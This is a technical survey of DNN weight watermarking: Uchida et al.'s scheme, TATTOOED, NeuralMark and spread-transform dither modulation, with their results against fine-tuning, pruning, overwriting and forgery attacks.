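Uchida and colleagues tried three designs for X. In the "direct" design, each bit is the sign of a single average. In the "difference" design, it is the sign of one average minus another. In the "random" design, every entry of X is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so each bit is spread over all 576 averages.

They compared the designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The host was a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier. The message was 256 ones, and λ was 0.01.

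| Design | Averages per bit | Test error | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | 1 | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | 2 | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 576 | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

With 10,000 test pictures, chance alone moves an error rate by about 0.3 percentage points, so the test errors hardly distinguish the designs, but the embedding losses do. If all bits read about equally well, a loss of 0.124 per bit corresponds to a statistic of about 2. In the direct design a single average has to reach that value, and the histogram of the weights did show a new peak near 2. The random design reached a statistic of almost 8 with no visible peak, because it spread each bit across the averages, so each average had to contribute only a little. Uchida and colleagues used random keys in all their other experiments.

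### Accuracy and payload

The longer paper gives results for three layers of the same network. The unmarked network's error is again 8.04%. The owner could read every bit except where the table shows otherwise.

| Averages in the layer | 256 bits | 512 bits | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 7.97% | 8.47% | 8.43% | 8.17% (28% of bits wrong) |
| 1,152 | 7.98% | 8.22% | 8.12% | 8.93% |
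| 2,304 | 7.92% | 7.84% | 7.84% | 7.75% |

Nagai and colleagues advise keeping the number of bits below the number of averages, since beyond that the problem becomes overdetermined. Embedding starts to fail only somewhat above that limit, because the owner needs only the sign of each statistic. By a standard result in geometry, R numbers can almost always satisfy P random sign conditions when P is well below 2R, and almost never when P is well above it. This matches the table, where 1,024 bits fit into 576 averages and 2,048 into 1,152, but 2,048 do not fit into 576. Adding bits does weaken the reading. In the smallest layer, the embedding loss rose from 0.0008 at 512 bits to 0.067 at 1,024.

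An owner can also embed the mark after the network has been trained. Uchida and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network with the embedding term and got a test error of 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same fine-tuning without it. They suggest this method for giving each recipient an individually marked copy. A third party without the labelled training data can use the trained network's own predictions as labels. With those labels, the test error was 7.75% with the mark and 7.86% without it.

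Uchida and colleagues also tried changing the weights without regard to the task. They looked for weights close to the originals that carried the message, minimising ½‖w − w₀‖² + λL_R. With λ = 1, the test error rose to 8.52% and 32% of the bits were wrong. With λ = 10 every bit was right, but the error reached 10.57%, and with λ = 100 it was 13.00%. They concluded that this kind of direct embedding is not effective. Their test was hard, however, because the message had almost one bit for every two averages. Direct addition after training, as in TATTOOED, is more promising when the codes are much longer.

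### Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

Uchida and colleagues considered fine-tuning the most likely threat, because people fine-tune shared models for ordinary reasons. They trained a marked network on CIFAR-10, then trained it again on the same pictures without the embedding term. The embedding loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0009, and all 256 bits survived. The bits also survived when the first training used Caltech-101, a set of pictures in 101 categories, and the second used CIFAR-10, though the loss rose from 0.006 to 0.016. Nagai and colleagues suggest that a mark near the network's input is safest, since fine-tuning tends to change those layers least.

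To test pruning, they set the smallest weights in the marked layer to zero. None of the 256 bits was wrong after they removed 65% of the weights, and only 2 were wrong after they removed 80%. Removing weights at random or starting with the largest did more damage to the message, as the correlation formula predicts. They compared these rates with published pruning of convolutional layers, which removed 16% to 65% of the weights in one classifier and 42% to 78% in another. They did not report the network's accuracy after pruning, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy an attacker would lose by pruning further.

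Distillation, in which a new network with random starting weights learns to imitate the old one's outputs, removed the mark completely. The copy had a test error of 8.40%, and 54% of the message bits read from it were wrong, which is no better than guessing. No mark that exists only in the weights could survive this. Nagai and colleagues thought the threat was limited in practice because the copier needs data similar to the original training set.

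Overwriting is cheaper. The attacker trains a second message into the same layer with a different key. The table shows the share of the original 256 bits that then read wrongly:

| New message | 576 averages | 1,152 averages | 2,304 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 31% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41% | 24% | 7% |
| 1,024 bits | 51% | 43% | 20% |
| 2,048 bits | 53% | 51% | 36% |

The damage depends mainly on the number of new bits per average, as expected if the new codes cause cross-code interference that is no longer being corrected. The attacker loses almost no accuracy. After 2,048 new bits had erased the mark in the middle layer, the test error was 7.61%, lower than that of the original network. The attackers in this test knew which layer held the mark and had the original training data. An outsider's success would therefore depend largely on finding the layer.

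### How the spread of the weights gives the mark away

Uchida and colleagues compared histograms of the marked and unmarked layers and saw no significant change with random keys. They left a systematic search for traces to later work. In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) found that the mark does change the distribution of the weights. They could use this change to detect the mark, estimate the length of the message and then overwrite the message.

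This is possible because the codes are unrelated to the host weights, so the two variances add. In the notation of the worked example, the variance of the marked weights is about σ² + γ²P. The histogram keeps its bell-like shape but becomes wider, which is easy to miss by eye. The extra variance grows with the number of bits, P, so an attacker who knows roughly what each bit adds, perhaps from marking similar networks, can divide the excess by that amount to estimate P.

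The attacker also has to know how wide the histogram was before marking. In the FFDNet example with orthogonal codes, the mark raised the variance by less than 3%, and unmarked layers can easily differ by more than that. The method works best on dense marks, such as 256 bits in 576 averages, where the pattern is large compared with the weights.

### What Adam does to the histogram

Uchida and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Many engineers prefer Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. Adam keeps a running average m of a weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by

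−η m/√v.

If a gradient keeps the same value g from step to step, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. The ratio m/√v is then about +1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η at every step, regardless of the size of g.

The embedding gradient is steady in this way. At each weight, it is close to −λ/2 times the sum of the codes' entries there, with each entry given the sign of its bit. Under SGD, weights with a large sum move fast and the others slowly, which gives a bell-shaped spread of changes. Under Adam, only the sign of the sum affects the step. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González compare the weights to ants marching in step along a trail. The weights that should rise do so together, as do those that should fall, so the histogram of changes has two spikes.

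The positions of the spikes match this account. In one FFDNet run with random codes, 32,140 steps of one millionth should move each weight by 0.032, and the measured spikes were at ±0.031. The original weights had a standard deviation of about 0.034, so the spikes were visible in the marked weights without comparison to the originals. Lowering λ does not directly slow the weights' movement, because λ cancels out of the ratio, but it does let the gradient of the denoising task dominate v, and a central peak then appears between the spikes.

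Keeping only the sign also discards information about the codes. For 256 orthogonal codes over 864 averages, this loss acts like interference between codes and limits the margin to about 2.4 while all the bits contribute equally. At that margin, about two bits stay wrong, however large the pattern becomes, until the bits that are already correct start to contribute less.

As a remedy, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González propose running Adam in different coordinates. At each step they multiply the layer's weights and gradients by a secret orthonormal matrix, which works like a rotation. Adam updates the rotated weights, and the inverse matrix turns them back. The rotated weights still move at equal speeds, but each real weight is a mixture of thousands of them, so its total change is a sum of many terms, and the changes form a bell curve instead of spikes. A full matrix for this layer would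 have almost 7 billion entries, so they use twelve identical blocks instead and store only one, which has about 48 million entries. They call the method block-orthonormal projection.

They judged visibility by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. They fitted the width of the reference curve, since an outsider may not know the original variance. The reference curve differs from the unmarked weights by 0.018, so values near that are practically invisible by this measure. The last column gives the quality of the cleaned pictures in decibels. Higher is better, and the unmarked network scored 32.13.

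| Codes | Optimiser | λ | Steps | Divergence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | SGD | 5 | 42,780 | 0.047 | 31.66 |
| Random | Adam | 1 | 32,140 | 0.211 | 32.10 |
| Random | Adam with projection | 1 | 14,840 | 0.027 | 32.08 |
| Orthogonal | SGD | 20 | 98,510 | 0.021 | 32.03 |
| Orthogonal | Adam | 10 | 57,230 | 0.471 | 32.10 |
| Orthogonal | Adam with projection | 10 | 7,150 | 0.023 | 32.09 |

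Projection brings Adam down to the level of SGD, with slightly better picture quality. It also shortens the embedding, most of all with orthogonal codes, because the mixing removes the limit of 2.4 on the margin. A low λ helps plain Adam too. With orthogonal codes and λ = 0.5, its divergence was only 0.028, but the histogram of weight changes still had spikes, which anyone with the original weights could see.

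Hiding which layer is marked makes the mark harder to remove without degrading the pictures. To corrupt 2% of the bits, an attacker has to prune 82% of the marked layer, which reduces picture quality to about 25 decibels. An attacker who doesn't know which layer is marked has to prune every layer at that rate, which reduces quality to below 18 decibels. But the projection does not remove the extra variance, because it was designed to restore the histogram's shape and the measure of success ignores the histogram's width. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González also did not test whether a program trained to recognise marks could still find one.

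### Detectors trained on weights

In *RIGA* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum took the defender's side and assumed an attacker who knows the training data, the network's design and the layer that holds the mark. This attacker trains many networks with and without marks, then trains a detector to tell their weights apart. The detector recognised Uchida and colleagues' marks with over 95% accuracy. It did almost as well against DeepSigns, a related scheme that disturbed the weight distribution less, so it must have picked up patterns that a histogram hardly shows. Some of those patterns may have come from the optimiser, since the set-up appears to have used Adam throughout.

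Their defence adds a third term to the training loss. A second network is trained to distinguish the marked weights from those of 500 unmarked networks, while the marked network is trained to make this harder. With this term, the detector's accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They can add the term to Uchida and colleagues' scheme or to their own, which also replaces the linear key X with a small neural network to make overwriting harder. After overwriting attacks on their own scheme, all 256 bits could still be read correctly.

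*Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) takes a simpler approach, choosing the distribution of the marked weights so that their spread matches that of the other weights. In one network the two spreads were 1.3252 and 1.3205.

The well-informed attacker needs a lot of computation to train enough networks for the detector to learn from. *DICTION* (2022), which describes another scheme for hiding marks, ran the same kind of test with a detector trained on 700 marked and 700 unmarked networks, but only for LeNet, a very small classifier of handwritten digits, because of the computation required. Nobody is likely to train hundreds of large language models for this purpose, so simple statistics such as the variance and the shape of the histogram are the more realistic threat for models of that size.

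### Training-time marks since 2025

The 2017 scheme is still the reference point for newer ones. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) calls it "VanillaMark" and describes it as the foundation of later weight-based methods. The paper accepts that the scheme resists fine-tuning and pruning, but lists overwriting and forging as its weaknesses. Forging requires no change to the model. Because X can be any matrix, a false claimant can draw random rows and reverse the signs of each row that gives the wrong bit, producing a key that extracts any chosen message from any network. An owner can prevent this by fixing the key in advance, for example by registering it before publication.

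*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, groups weight watermarks with "invasive fingerprinting", its term for identifiers that an owner adds by changing the model. According to the survey, the early schemes are the theoretical basis for marking language models, and their principles apply to large transformers, the networks behind those models. Newer methods it covers choose particular weights to carry the mark, or transform the weights without changing the outputs.

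The main objection in recent work, raised again in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), is that detecting the mark requires access to the weights. *SEAL* addresses this with two tests, one that reads the weights and one that only queries the model. In its experiments, both tests perfectly separated copies of a marked model from unrelated models. The objection is weaker for models with public weights, since an owner can download a suspect file and correlate it with the key. For those models, the computation needed for embedding matters more, because a training-time mark requires a separate training run for every copy with its own message.

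## TATTOOED: adding the codes to a finished model

TATTOOED embeds a message without a training run by adding the spreading codes to finished weights, as in the worked example. Pagnotta and colleagues first posted the scheme in 2022 and presented it at a computer security conference in December 2024. On a network of 198,656 weights, embedding a 19-character text took 11 seconds and reading it back took 2 seconds. The time grows with the number of bits multiplied by the number of weights. At the same speed, embedding the same text in all the weights of a 7-billion-weight language model would take four or five days.

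### From key to marked weights

The owner starts with a 512-bit secret key. The program uses this key to derive two seeds, which are starting points for a pseudo-random number generator. One seed produces the spreading codes and the other sets up the error correction.

The text in most of the experiments, "TATTOOED watermark!", is 152 bits long. A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code doubles this to 304 bits. The code consists of many small checks, each of which covers a few bits and requires the number of 1s among them to be even. In TATTOOED, every bit takes part in three checks, and there are half as many checks as bits, so each check covers six bits on average. If a single bit is read wrongly, all three of its checks fail, which identifies the wrong bit.

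The program places a preamble of 200 random bits before these 304 bits, which makes the payload P 504 bits long. Anyone with the key can regenerate the preamble and use its known bits to measure the signal and the noise when reading the watermark. A second watermark, a one-kilobyte image, takes more than 16,000 bits, including its check bits and preamble.

The program then adds the 504 bits to the weights by the rule of the worked example. Each bit has its own random code, with one entry for each weight the owner has selected. The owner also keeps a copy of the unmarked weights, because TATTOOED uses reference-based extraction, and can compare this copy with a suspect model to undo a reordering of the weights.

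### Reading the message

To read the message, the owner subtracts the stored weights from the suspect model's weights and correlates the difference with each code, which gives 504 correlation statistics. The program multiplies the first 200 by the known preamble bits, so every correctly read bit gives a positive number. Their mean estimates the signal, and their standard deviation estimates the noise. The detection margin d is the mean divided by the standard deviation. With 200 bits, the noise estimate is typically within about 5% of the true value.

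The program divides the other 304 statistics by the estimated signal, so that a bit without noise would equal exactly +1 or −1. It then passes them and the noise level to the LDPC decoder.

The decoder needs the noise level to weigh a bit's own reading against the checks. Suppose a check covers six bits. The first gives a weak reading of 0.3 in favour of a 0. The other five give readings of full strength, 1, and together imply that the first bit should be a 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the first bit's own reading favours a 0 by about 11 to 1, but the other five favour a 1 by about 600 to 1, so the decoder should change the bit. If the same readings come with a noise standard deviation of 2, any of the five could easily be wrong, and one error among them would reverse the conclusion. The odds are then 1.16 to 1 for a 0 and only 1.002 to 1 for a 1, so the check gives no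 reason to change the bit. The decoder applies this reasoning to all the checks and repeats it with the updated odds.

Finally, the program compares the decoded message with the expected one and accepts the model as marked if at least 90% of the bits match, or at least 137 bits of a 152-bit message. If the bits from an unrelated model behave like coin tosses, that many will match less than once in 10²⁵ tests. Pagnotta and colleagues mention that even a match above 58% could count as reasonable proof. That would be far too lenient for 152 bits, because it would happen by chance about once in 50 tests.

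### Choosing the gain by grid search

Pagnotta and colleagues chose γ by trial, rather than calculating a lower and an upper limit as in the worked example. They tried 27 values: 0.0001 to 0.0009 in steps of 0.0001, 0.001 to 0.009 in steps of 0.001, and 0.01 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01. They chose 0.09 because they could read the whole message and the networks performed about as well as before.

This was the largest value in the grid, so the search did not find an upper limit. It was unlikely to find a lower limit either, because in reference-based extraction γ cancels out of the margin while the marked weights are unchanged. A perfect reading before any attack therefore does not distinguish a strong mark from a weak one. The paper gives no accuracy or survival figures for the other 26 values. A more useful search would record the accuracy at each gain and the margin after a fixed amount of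 fine-tuning and pruning. The owner could then choose the smallest gain that leaves enough margin.

At γ = 0.09, the networks performed as follows with the text watermark:

| Network | Task | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy | 84.35% | 84.30% |
| Four fully connected layers | MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy | 97.57% | 97.45% |
| Four convolutional layers | ESC-50 sound recordings, accuracy | 57.77% | 57.32% |
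| Two recurrent layers | WikiText-2 text, perplexity | 155.59 | 154.63 |

Perplexity measures a language model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the difference is five pictures. An owner would not notice a loss on any of the four tasks.

### Fine-tuning, retraining and REFIT

For the fine-tuning test, Pagnotta and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 40,000 MNIST pictures, embedded the text and trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 new pictures. They repeated the test with VGG-16, CIFAR-10 and the image watermark. They could read the message perfectly after every epoch.

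In a harsher test, TATTOOED trained each network on 30,000 pictures for 100 epochs, marked it and retrained it on 30,000 new pictures for 1,000 epochs. Again, no bit was wrong at any point. Accuracy on held-out pictures rose during the retraining, which the paper takes as a sign that the weights had changed substantially. For CIFAR-10 the rise is doubtful evidence, because the collection has only 50,000 training pictures and two separate sets of 30,000 would use up its test pictures as well.

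TATTOOED also tests its watermark against REFIT, a set of fine-tuning methods designed to remove watermarks. The basic method uses a high learning rate, so each training step changes the weights a lot. A second method adds unlabelled pictures from another collection. A third, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the task, so the attacker can change the others more. The fourth combines the second and third. The attacker trained for as many epochs as the owner had, which is more effort than a thief would normally spend. The outside pictures weakened the signal more than plain fine-tuning did, but the owner could still read all 152 bits after every epoch of all four attacks.

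By contrast, REFIT defeated the four earlier watermarks in the paper's comparison. Three of them rely on prearranged answers to secret queries, and fine-tuning can change those answers directly. The fourth, RIGA, reads its message from the weights without a stored copy of the original weights. TATTOOED's detector had the original weights, so part of its advantage comes from how it reads the message.

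A gain of 0.09 would also make it easy for the mark to survive. If the pattern covered all 198,656 weights of a network the size of the one in the timing test, random changes would have to reach almost 8 per weight to reduce the margin to 5. In the worked example, a real fine-tuning run changed each weight by 0.0018. The experiments therefore don't show whether a much fainter mark would survive.

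### Pruning

In the abstract of the 2024 version, Pagnotta and colleagues say that an owner can verify the mark even after 99% of the weights have been altered. Their pruning experiment in the 2022 version includes that level. They set a growing share of VGG-16's weights to zero, chosen at random by their description, and read the text watermark each time. They report signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, and the fourth column gives these as margins. The next part explains the last column.

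| Weights pruned | Accuracy | Message bits correct | Margin (d) | Calculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.32% | 100% | 54 | 54 |
| 50% | 80.66% | 100% | 52 | 44 |
| 75% | 10.02% | 100% | 31 | 31 |
| 90% | 10.00% | 100% | 20 | 19 |
| 95% | 10.00% | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 10.00% | 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 99.75% | 10.00% | 90.32% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 99.99% | 10.00% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing, so the network is already useless when 75% of its weights are gone. A thief has no reason to prune that far, and the owner would have little reason to sue over a useless model, so the row for 50% is the last one of practical interest. People who prune seriously usually retrain the network afterwards to recover its accuracy, and the paper does not test that combination.

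The error correction made almost no difference in this experiment. At a margin of 4.2, only about one coded bit in 75,000 would be misread without correction. At 1.3, about 10% would be misread, and about 10% of the bits in the final message were also wrong, so correction no longer reduced the error rate. An LDPC code is most useful between these margins, where the table has no entries. The 0% in the last row presumably records a failed decoding, because even random bits would match about half the message.

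### A pattern much larger than the weights

The reported accuracies are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Under the formula, each weight changes by 0.09 times a sum of 504 random signs, so the pattern has a standard deviation of 0.09 × √504, or about 2.0. Weights in trained networks of this kind are usually a few hundredths in size. For weights with σ = 0.05, as in the worked example, the relative perturbation ρ would be about 40, or 4,000%. For the image watermark, the pattern would have a standard deviation of almost 12.

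A network with this much noise added to its weights should do no better than guessing. The GPT-2 model in the worked example had already lost much of its ability at a noise level of 0.025. Yet Pagnotta and colleagues report accuracy losses of less than half a percentage point. Their histograms of the MNIST network's weights with and without the mark also nearly coincide, although the marked one should be many times wider. Even a single code would be obvious at this gain, because adding or subtracting 0.09 would split a bell curve with σ = 0.05 into two humps.

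The printed pseudocode does not resolve the problem. Its loop adds each code to the stored original weights instead of to the running total, so a program that followed it literally would keep only the last bit's code and lose the other 503 bits. The experiments must therefore have used a different program. Training the marked network further might repair its accuracy, but it would not explain the matching histograms.

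The most obvious explanation is an unreported normalisation step. If the program scaled each code to length 1, every entry would shrink from ±1 to ±1/√R. In a network of 198,656 weights, the pattern would then have a standard deviation of 0.0045, which is small enough to explain both the accuracy and the histograms.

The pruning margins, however, point towards a large pattern. As in the worked example, pruned weights bring back host interference when the owner subtracts the originals. The larger the weights are compared with the pattern, the faster pruning reduces the margin. If q is the share of weights pruned at random and r is σ divided by γ√(P − 1), then

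d = √(R(1 − q)/(P − 1)) / √(1 + r²q/(1 − q)).

The last column of the table uses r = 1/9, a pattern nine times as large as the weights, and R = 1.9 million. This R is plausible, because a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 usually has about 15 million weights and the paper describes marking a randomly selected portion. Up to 99.75% pruning, the calculated margins are within about a sixth of the reported ones.

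By contrast, a faint pattern 5% as large as the weights, spread over 15 million of them, would give a margin of about 6 after 50% pruning and below 0.1 after 99%. Codes scaled to length 1 would give a margin of about 3 after 25% pruning if σ is 0.05, compared with the reported 54. The detector could avoid this loss by skipping the zeroed weights, but the printed version does not. If it had, the margins at 99% and 99.75% pruning should have been about 6.2 and 3.1, higher than reported.

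So the accuracies and histograms are consistent with a faint pattern, but the pruning margins would require an enormous one. The 2022 paper does not give a normalisation, and a simple one would not reconcile the two sets of results. Until somebody reproduces the experiments with a documented gain, 0.09 is no guide to how strong a pattern another network needs or can tolerate.

### False alarms

Pagnotta and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and embedded the image watermark in 50 of them, with the same codes each time. The detector found the mark in all 50 and in none of the others.

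Fifty unmarked networks are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5.8% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests, so the experiment can rule out only rates above about 6%. The same limit applies to missed marks. The calculation above is much better evidence. It puts the probability of a chance match below one in 10²⁵ for the shorter message, but it assumes that the owner fixed the key, the message and the original weights before looking at the suspect model. A dishonest claimant would choose them afterwards.

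### Forging an original

TATTOOED is vulnerable to the forgery described in the worked example, in which a claimant subtracts an invented pattern from the released weights and calls the result the "original". The detector then reads the forger's message with a margin as high as the true owner's. If the invented pattern is weak, the false original is also as accurate as the true one, so a judge cannot expose it by testing accuracy.

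Comparing the two originals does not settle the dispute either, because each side can show that its own watermark is present in the other's "original". If the true original is w, the owner's pattern is s and the forger's is f, then the released model is w + s and the false original is w + s − f. The owner subtracts the true original from the false one and gets s − f, which contains the owner's mark. The forger subtracts the false original from the true one and gets f − s, which contains the forger's mark.

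Pagnotta and colleagues argue that a rival would have to guess the owner's secret key, and that the chance of guessing even 256 bits correctly is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The key's secrecy protects against someone who wants to read or erase the owner's mark, but not against a forger, who can use a new key.

TATTOOED also suggests that the owner register copyright in the model when inserting the mark, to gain an advantage in a dispute. A dated record does counter the forgery if, before releasing anything, the owner deposits the marked model and a cryptographic hash of the unmarked weights, the key and the message. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about a large file but changes if anyone alters it. The forger can't produce an earlier record, because the false original depends on the released weights. The date then shows who had the model first, and the watermark shows that the suspect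 copy descends from it.

### Writing a second mark over the first

An attacker who cannot forge the evidence might try to destroy it by adding another watermark. Pagnotta and colleagues argue that the properties of spread-spectrum codes protect the original watermark, but they report no overwriting experiment. The margin formula supports their argument if the attacker does not know the codes. In the worked example of 100 bits in a million weights, the attacker's pattern would need a standard deviation of 0.125 to bring the reference-based margin down to 2. That is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the weights and would ruin the network.

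In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, where each bit depends on at most a few thousand averages, a second message erased the first. TATTOOED spreads each bit across every selected weight, so a second random pattern disturbs each bit much less.

### Marks derived from the key

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* proposes NeuralMark, a scheme applied during training that addresses both forging and overwriting. It builds on the method of Uchida and colleagues, which uses a secret matrix, here called K, as the key. In that method, a false claimant can use gradient descent to fit K to any chosen message without changing the weights. This is the original embedding procedure with the roles of K and the weights swapped.

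NeuralMark makes the message a hash of K, so the claimant can't choose it freely. Any change to K changes the message unpredictably, so the claimant can't use gradient descent to find a matching key and can only try keys one after another. The verifier checks that the message is the hash of K and requires at least 88.29% of its 256 bits, or 227 bits, to match those in the weights. A given false key has a less than 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing.

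The same hash also selects the weights that carry the mark. The program repeats the message along the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. It then does the same to the shortened list. For example, with 16 weights, an owner's message of 1010 and an attacker's message of 0110, each side has eight weights after one round, and they share four of them. After a second round each side has four and they share none. The experiments on image classifiers used four rounds, which leave about one weight in 16. By the same proportion, an attacker with an unrelated key would select only about one in 16 of the owner's weights.

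Deriving the filter from the hash prevents the following forgery. If the owner could choose the filter separately, a forger could use the identity matrix as K, so that each bit is read from a single number, and compute its hash. The forger could then choose a filter that picks out weights with the required signs. The message would be a genuine hash of the key and would match the weights perfectly.

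Embedding the mark hardly changed performance. A ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy went from 76.23% to 76.34% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.76% to 94.50% on CIFAR-10. In the forging experiment, learned keys extracted the chosen false message perfectly from networks marked by Uchida and colleagues' method. Against NeuralMark, false messages matched 48.56% and 49.41% of the bits on the two datasets, about the same as guessing. These averages come from only ten random forgeries, with no search for a better key, so they confirm only that unrelated keys do no better than chance. Protection against a determined forger depends on the hash function.

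The overwriting test was more demanding. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* assumes an attacker who knows which layer is marked and has the training data but can train for only 100 epochs. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 that the owner marked while training it on CIFAR-100. The attacker then trained it on CIFAR-10 while embedding a new message. The strength λ is the weight of the new message in the attacker's training loss. In each pair, the first figure is the accuracy and the second is the share of the owner's bits that could still be read correctly.

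| Attack | Uchida and colleagues' method | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, learning rate 0.001 | 93.30%, 100% | 93.65%, 100% |
| λ = 1,000, learning rate 0.001 | 92.89%, 53.90% | 93.09%, 100% |
| λ = 1, learning rate 0.005 | 92.17%, 73.04% | 91.76%, 99.60% |
| λ = 1, learning rate 0.01 | 91.79%, 62.10% | 91.58%, 92.18% |
| λ = 1, learning rate 0.1 | 79.68%, 47.26% | 75.20%, 50.78% |

A very strong second message erased the older mark with almost no loss of accuracy but left NeuralMark intact. Higher learning rates did more damage. A rate of 0.01 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and left 236 of the 256 bits correct, only nine more than the verifier requires. A rate of 0.1 removed the mark but also destroyed much of the network's accuracy. The table does not include any rates between these two, where an attacker might remove the mark with a moderate loss of accuracy.

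Extra filtering helps only to a limited extent. At the learning rate of 0.01, six rounds left 94.92% of the bits correct, but eight rounds left 89.84%, because fewer weights carried each bit. If the attacker's message also passed through its own filter, as the argument about overlap implies, it missed most of the owner's weights. An attacker who wrote several messages with different keys, or one message without a filter, would reach more of them. The paper does not report testing either approach.

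Deriving the mark from a key would not by itself protect TATTOOED against forgery. Its codes already come from a key, and a forger can follow the same derivation before subtracting the pattern. The forgery works because the forger can choose the "original". Blind extraction removes that choice because it doesn't use an original, and a hash can then stop the forger from fitting a key to the weights.

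The owner of a large network can read the message blindly. With the text watermark in 15 million weights and σ = 0.05, even the smallest gain in the TATTOOED grid, 0.0001, gives a blind margin of 7.7. The pattern's standard deviation is then 0.0022, about 4% of σ.

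## Two ways to stop the host weights disturbing the message

In the worked example, blind extraction needed a gain of 0.00025 because the network's own weights produced nearly all the noise. But the owner knows those weights before embedding the message and can calculate how much they will add to each code's correlation. Host-aware embedding uses this knowledge to choose a pattern that the host weights do not disturb, and extraction remains blind.

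### Cancelling the interference in advance

For a single bit b with code c, the host interference is c·w. The simplest host-aware rule subtracts it while adding the signal:

w′ = w + (γb − c·w/R)c.

Correlating the code with itself gives R, so the statistic becomes

y = c·w + R(γb − c·w/R) = γRb.

The host interference has gone, and without later changes the reader cannot misread the bit.

Cancelling the host weights' interference changes each weight only slightly. Since c·w has a standard deviation of σ√R, the correction c·w/R is typically about σ/√R per weight. In the worked example this is 0.00005, a fifth of the original gain. The gain now only has to be large enough for the message to survive later changes to the weights. Against fine-tuning of 0.0018 per weight, it can be as low as 0.000009, the same as in reference-based extraction, but the owner no longer has to store the original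 weights or prove their age.

For 100 bits, the owner applies the rule once for each code. The whole pattern then has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, which is 1% of σ instead of 5%. By the square law, the expected harm to the network falls to about 4% of its earlier value. The codes still interfere slightly with one another, which lowers the margin from 5 to 4.8. The owner can avoid this interference by solving for all 100 corrections together.

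Malvar and Florencio introduced this kind of cancellation, under the name improved spread spectrum, for media watermarks. In some of their examples it raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels, a tenfold increase in the margin. The gain can be larger in weights. If one bit may change each weight by 0.0001 in total and the same fine-tuning follows, plain addition gives a margin of 2.0 and cancellation gives 48.

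Pruning undoes much of this advantage, because the cancellation works only while all the weights are present. After a random half of them are set to zero, the surviving half of the correction no longer matches the surviving host weights. With a gain of γ = 0.000009, the margin drops to 0.2, and decoding is little better than guessing. To keep a margin of 5 after such pruning, the owner has to return to a gain of 0.00025. Rounding to four bits does much less harm, and a gain of 0.000027 is enough to withstand it.

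### Two interleaved sets of values

Cancellation always moves the statistic to one of two values, +γR or −γR, however far away it started. Spread-transform dither modulation (ST-DM) reduces this movement by using many values for each bit. The values for a 0 are spaced Δ apart, at 0, ±Δ, ±2Δ and so on, and the values for a 1 lie halfway between them. The owner moves the statistic to the nearest value for the desired bit, and the reader recovers the bit by finding which value is nearest to the statistic.

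The eight-chip code shows how this works. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the owner wants to write a 0 into the eight weights in the second row:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Original weights | 0.050 | −0.020 | 0.030 | −0.040 | 0.010 | −0.060 | 0.020 | −0.030 | 0.16 |
| Marked weights | 0.055 | −0.025 | 0.035 | −0.035 | 0.005 | −0.065 | 0.025 | −0.035 | 0.20 |

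The statistic starts at 0.16. The nearest value that encodes a 0 is 0.20, so the owner raises the statistic by 0.04 by adding 0.005 times the code. If the reader used the sign of the statistic instead, the owner would have to lower it by more than 0.16 to write the same bit. ST-DM never changes the statistic by more than Δ/2, which is 0.05 here.

Because the values are close together, the message also survives only small changes. The nearest values for a 1 are 0.15 and 0.25, so a later shift of more than 0.025 makes the reader choose the wrong bit. A shift of more than 0.075 brings the statistic closest to the next value for a 0, so the reading is correct again, but only by luck. After large changes, the reader is as likely to get each bit wrong as right.

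The change needed to embed the message no longer depends on the size of the host weights. In the worked example with fine-tuning of 0.0018 per weight, a Δ of 36 makes the limit of Δ/4 equal to five standard deviations of the fine-tuning noise. The owner then moves each statistic by about 10 on average, or 0.00001 per weight, compared with 0.00005 for cancellation. A 100-bit pattern would change each weight by only about 0.0001. Saving the file in the bfloat16 format would erase many changes this small, so the number format now sets the lower limit on the size of the change.

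### Dither modulation in the training loss

Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, built ST-DM into training instead of applying it to finished weights. They kept the averaged weights, the random key and the cross-entropy loss of Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and changed only the function that turns a statistic y into an estimate of the bit. In place of the sigmoid they used

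θ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−α sin βy)).

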